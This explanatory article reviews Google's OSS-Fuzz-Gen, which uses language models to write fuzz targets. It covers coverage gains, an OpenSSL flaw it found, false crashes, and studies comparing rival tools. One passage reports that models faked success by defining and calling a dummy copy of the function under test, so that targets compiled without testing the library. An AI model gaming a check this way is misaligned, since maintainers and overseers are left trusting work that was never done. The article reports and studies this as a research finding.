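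By November 2024, the number of projects in which generated targets added coverage had risen from 160 to 272. Google counted more than 370,000 newly covered lines and 26 new vulnerabilities, all in projects that had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. According to OSS-Fuzz-Gen's documentation, the existing targets could not reach the bugs it lists, so running those targets for longer would not have found them.

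The prediction was therefore right, but the framework found relatively few vulnerabilities. OSS-Fuzz-Gen's own count had reached only 30 by around August 2025, according to a copy of its front page held by Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. OSS-Fuzz as a whole had found over 11,000 in eight years, or nearly 1,400 a year. Google thought its results probably contained more vulnerabilities than it had reported, because people still had to review the crashes.

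The coverage gains were uneven too. They averaged about 1,360 lines per project, but the largest took one project from 77 covered lines to 5,434, which Google describes as a 7,000% increase. The copy on Ecosyste.ms identifies the project as oneDNN, a deep-learning library, and shows that the build for its human-written targets included only 210 lines of the library, so most of the gain came from code that build had left out.

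### A new flaw in OpenSSL

The best-known of the 26 vulnerabilities is CVE-2024-9143, in OpenSSL's code for elliptic-curve cryptography. Programs can give OpenSSL the polynomial that defines the arithmetic for some elliptic curves, and an invalid polynomial could make OpenSSL read or write memory outside a buffer. Google reported the flaw on 16 September 2024, and OpenSSL published a fix a month later. Google believes the flaw had been there for two decades and that no existing human-written fuzz target could have found it.

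This is better evidence than the 2023 rediscovery of a known OpenSSL bug. Nobody had published this flaw, so the model could not have learned about it and the team could not have chosen it as a test.

The flaw was not very dangerous, however. TechRadar's *Google's AI-powered bug hunting tool finds a host of concerning open source* called it medium-severity and said it might let attackers run their own code. OpenSSL rated its severity low because the protocols its developers knew of either allow only a fixed list of curves or encode the polynomial in a way that cannot represent the harmful values.

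### Why line coverage is an incomplete measure

The cJSON bug was in a function that already had a human-written fuzz target, but a generated target that called the same function found the bug after the older one had missed it. As with GStreamer's division-by-zero bug, reaching the function was not enough. Google explains that the same code can behave differently under different flags and configurations. If a target always ends its text with a zero byte, it may run every line of a parser without exposing that the parser reads too far when that byte is missing.

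This makes the 2023 results harder to interpret, because Google reported them almost entirely as coverage. It also means a framework that kept only targets that ran new lines could discard some useful ones.

### What Google changed in the framework

Google attributes the November results to two changes, one of which was better context in the prompts. The team indexed OSS-Fuzz projects so that the framework could automatically retrieve function and type definitions, places where the project calls a function, and existing unit tests. This reduced guesswork, because models tend to invent details that a prompt leaves out. The change also fits the finding by Zhang and colleagues that example code helped far more than documentation.

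The other change was to repair mistakes that appear only when a target runs, as Zhang and colleagues had recommended. In one example, a target for the database engine SQLite crashed because it tried to open a piece of data in a table that didn't exist, so the model added a command to create the table first. After a longer run, the framework also used the model to judge whether each crash came from the library or the fuzz target.

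*FalseCrashReducer* (Amusuo, Liu and colleagues, October 2025) describes a later version of OSS-Fuzz-Gen. All three people who wrote the 2023 post also co-wrote this paper. This version used several agents, meaning language models that can choose their own steps and use tools. One drafts a fuzz target, another revises it, and two more analyse its coverage and its crashes. Between them they can compile code, search the project's source and run a debugger. The agents repeat this cycle until the system finds what it classifies as a real bug, coverage stops growing, or they reach a fixed number of rounds.

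### The post's three goals

The most ambitious of the post's three longer-term goals was for OSS-Fuzz to generate new fuzz targets continuously, with no manual work. In November 2024, Google still listed this as a future plan, along with triage reliable enough to need no human review. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026), Google's July 2026 announcement of new OSS-Fuzz features, still lists maintaining fuzz targets among the burdens on maintainers. It says the 2023 work let models write and improve targets "with less effort from maintainers", which falls well short of the original goal.

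Google did extend the framework to Python and Java, but with limited results. Its list has 30 bugs, and nearly all of those with a named project are in C or C++ code. One entry is a Java vulnerability that could let an attacker run code, but the project's maintainers had not yet assessed it.

*Coverage-Guided Multi-Agent Harness Generation for Java Library Fuzzing* (Loose, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) describes a failed outside attempt to use OSS-Fuzz-Gen for Java. The researchers wanted to compare the framework with their own system on seven methods from six Java libraries, but they could not get it to produce working targets, mainly because it failed to parse the model's output. They tried to fix this several times without success. Their own system ran on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. If they used the same model with OSS-Fuzz-Gen, that may have contributed to the failure, since the framework's documentation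 listed only Google and OpenAI models as supported.

Later work supports the idea of generating Java fuzz targets. Loose and colleagues built a system that found three new bugs in libraries already on OSS-Fuzz, at an average cost of $3.20 per target. All 14 crashes it recorded came from real bugs.

The remaining goal was to automate onboarding, so that a project could join OSS-Fuzz without anyone writing its first target. OSS-Fuzz-Gen has worked towards this. The slides *Intro to OSS-Fuzz-Gen* describe its aim as turning a GitHub repository into a complete OSS-Fuzz project, with a meaningful target and the build script and configuration files that a developer otherwise has to write. But in July 2026 Kilian and Ingram directed new projects to the "standard onboarding workflow", so automatic onboarding had not become the normal way to join.

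OSS-Fuzz-Gen was under active development in 2025. The copy on Ecosyste.ms lists 420 code changes in the preceding year, more than half of the project's total. Researchers still used it as a standard point of comparison in 2026. However, Google's July 2026 announcement is mainly about repairing bugs, with AI-written fuzz targets as background.

### False crashes

OSS-Fuzz-Gen is especially prone to false crashes because it often targets functions deep inside a project, where coverage is low, and so bypasses the code that normally prepares and checks their data.

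Amusuo and colleagues give an example from LibRaw, a library that reads camera image files. One internal function expects a pointer to a complete object describing an image. The generated target gave it random bytes instead, roughly as follows:

```cpp
// Simplified illustration of a misused library call.
auto junk = provider.ConsumeBytes<uint8_t>(length);
raw.crxDecodePlane(junk.data(), plane);  // Needs a finished CrxImage object.
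```

The function relies on its caller to pass a valid object, so it doesn't check the object's contents. It takes the image's dimensions and the locations of its parts from the random bytes, and soon reads memory it should not. If the rest of LibRaw always builds the object correctly, no camera file can cause this crash.

The paper measures how common the problem is. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate targets for 1,555 functions from 336 projects, with ten attempts per function and up to five revisions per attempt. The existing system recorded 5,080 crashes and itself classified about 70% of them as false. Even with the paper's two new agents, model fees were about 94 cents per target, or $43.50 per project.

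One of these agents tries to prevent false crashes. Before the framework writes a target, the agent studies how the project uses the function and writes rules for calling it. For the LibRaw function, the rules include running a particular setup function first. The agent reduced the number of crashes by 4.8% overall, and by 2.6% to 8.1% in the three batches, with almost no loss of coverage. The share of targets that followed every rule, as measured with the same Gemini model, rose from 39% to 63%.

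The effect on crashes was small because the rules apply only to the function under test. The researchers examined 20 remaining crashes. Twelve were in other functions that the target called, and four were deeper in the library.

The other agent examines crashes that the existing system has classified as real. It traces the code that calls the crashing function and judges whether input from a public entry point could cause the same failure. It rejected 57% to 65% of these crashes in the three batches. This leaves people fewer crashes to review, but the rejection rate does not show how many rejections were correct.

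The accuracy results were less encouraging. The researchers reviewed 20 of the agent's analyses and found only 10 reliable, four of which concerned real bugs. When they ran the agent three times on each of 200 crashes, it reached the same verdict all three times for 68% of them. They did not measure how many real bugs it discarded.

Some disagreements were about what counts as a bug. In FlexBuffers, a data-format library, one function reads the last two bytes of a buffer without checking that the buffer has two bytes. The agent dismissed the crash because the project's own command-line program checks the data first, but another program that uses the library might not. Whether the missing check is a vulnerability depends on whether the library or its callers are responsible for checking the data, and the source code may not make that clear.

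### Tests by other researchers

Two research groups compared OSS-Fuzz-Gen with their own tools in 2026, and both found that it performed much worse. Each group designed its own comparison and stood to gain from a good result for its tool. The groups used different models, so their figures are not comparable with each other.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation*, tested HarnessAgent on 243 functions, each from a different OSS-Fuzz project. The tool can look up definitions, header files and examples of use while it writes or repairs a fuzz target. Sheng and colleagues tested QuartetFuzz, which researches the rules for calling a library and then tries to break its own target before accepting it. They chose 100 reliable human-written targets, hid them from the tools, and had each tool write a replacement for the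 same function.

| Comparison | Model | Measure | OSS-Fuzz-Gen | Rival tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarnessAgent | GPT-5-Mini | C functions with a working target after three attempts | 55.4% | 87.7% |
| HarnessAgent | GPT-5-Mini | C++ functions with a working target after three attempts | 54.5% | 81.5% |
| QuartetFuzz | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Functions with a target that built and gained coverage | 64% | 96% |
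| QuartetFuzz | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Average line coverage | 10.8% | 17.7% |
| QuartetFuzz | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Average branch coverage | 9.2% | 17.5% |

In the HarnessAgent study, a simplified system that gave the model only error messages did about as well as OSS-Fuzz-Gen, with success rates of 60.0% for C and 55.1% for C++. This suggests that OSS-Fuzz-Gen's prepared context helped that model little. However, OSS-Fuzz-Gen cost about 6 cents per successful function, compared with 22 cents for HarnessAgent.

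QuartetFuzz led by 6.9 points in line coverage and 8.3 in branch coverage largely because its targets failed less often, and Sheng and colleagues counted every failed target as zero. Among working targets, average line coverage works out to about 17% for OSS-Fuzz-Gen and 18% for QuartetFuzz, although the two groups of functions are not identical. The researchers also modified OSS-Fuzz-Gen so that both tools had matching inputs, and they tested only public functions, whereas Google built OSS-Fuzz-Gen largely for poorly covered code further inside a project.

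QuartetFuzz also matched the line coverage of the human-written targets, at 17.7%. This supports the 2023 claim that a model can write targets, at least when somebody has already chosen a suitable function.

Yang and colleagues found that a target could also look successful because the model had written a dummy version of the function under test inside it and called that, so the code compiled without testing the library. When models were given minimal context and targets weren't checked for such fakes, 10 of the 56 apparently successful targets from GPT-5-Mini contained them, as did 24 of 61 from DeepSeek V3.2. HarnessAgent rejects any target that defines a function with the same name as the one under test.

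Even with this check, the researchers found 43 false crashes and 15 real bugs when they ran HarnessAgent's targets on 11 widely used libraries for an hour per target. Some targets called functions before the library was ready, released memory that the library still owned, or passed the wrong buffer size. Libpcap, which captures network traffic, had nine false crashes and no real bugs.

QuartetFuzz did better, attributing 44 of the 81 crashes during generation and testing to its own targets and fixing those targets. Sheng and colleagues sent maintainers 42 reports, including five that needed specially prepared sample inputs. Maintainers fixed or confirmed 29, rejected two and had yet to review 11. Careful checking can therefore keep most false crashes away from maintainers, though this deployment was much smaller than OSS-Fuzz.

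People make the same mistakes when they write targets. Sheng and colleagues also audited 586 targets in use on OSS-Fuzz and reported faults in 53, of which maintainers confirmed 45. One OpenSSL target called functions in the wrong order. After the researchers corrected it, the fuzzer found a memory error that had been in OpenSSL for over 25 years.

The group also asked the maintainers of 50 OSS-Fuzz projects about working together on AI-generated targets and bug reports. 58% never replied, and the other responses ranged from interest to refusal. Their main concern was trust, because earlier automated tools had sent them many convincing crash reports that turned out to describe mistakes in the fuzz target. A system that produced more targets without better checking could add to this problem for them.

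### Fuzzing or reading the code?

Part of the case for using models to write fuzz targets was that they seemed poor at finding bugs by reading code, as Hawkes argued in 2024. The best systems are no longer poor at this. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) compared two Google tools on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, from April to September 2026. BigSleep, a language-model agent, reviewed new code once a day and wrote a test case for each bug it found. Fuzzilli, a fuzzer that Groß created, continuously generated JavaScript programs and ran them in V8.

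Groß counted 45 vulnerabilities found by BigSleep and 37 found by Fuzzilli, including only reports that led to a fix and were not marked as duplicates or intended behaviour. Before this filtering, Fuzzilli had more reports labelled as vulnerabilities, 178 to BigSleep's 95, but many were duplicates or needed no action.

Matching the tools' bug reports gave an overlap of 25%, but this method tends to miss matches. In separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, the potential overlap was about 60%. By either estimate, many bugs could be found by only one approach, and Groß recommends using both.

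This comparison did not test AI-written fuzz targets. Fuzzilli is a specialised tool that experts built for JavaScript engines, and V8 already had a mature fuzzing setup. Many OSS-Fuzz libraries have large areas of code that no target reaches, so a new target could add much more there than in V8. But an agent that reads code can examine those areas without a target, and none of these studies compared the two approaches on such libraries.

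Fuzzing may cost less than scanning code with AI agents. Groß could not compare their costs fairly, because Google had not tuned either tool for cost per bug. Kilian and Ingram argue that repeatedly scanning large projects with the strongest models is too expensive for most maintainers, and that agents produce many false reports. A fuzz target needs the model only when somebody creates or updates it, and can then run for years on ordinary computers. Kilian and Ingram also credit OSS-Fuzz with a false-positive rate near zero, but newly generated targets would not match that rate without careful checking.

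Google has also used language models to fix bugs. In January 2024, it reported that an experimental system had resolved 15% of the bugs it was given. Since July 2026, OSS-Fuzz has attached patches from CodeMender, a Google DeepMind agent, to some reports of memory errors in C and C++ projects. Google tests each patch automatically, and during the trial period its engineers also review the patches before maintainers see them.
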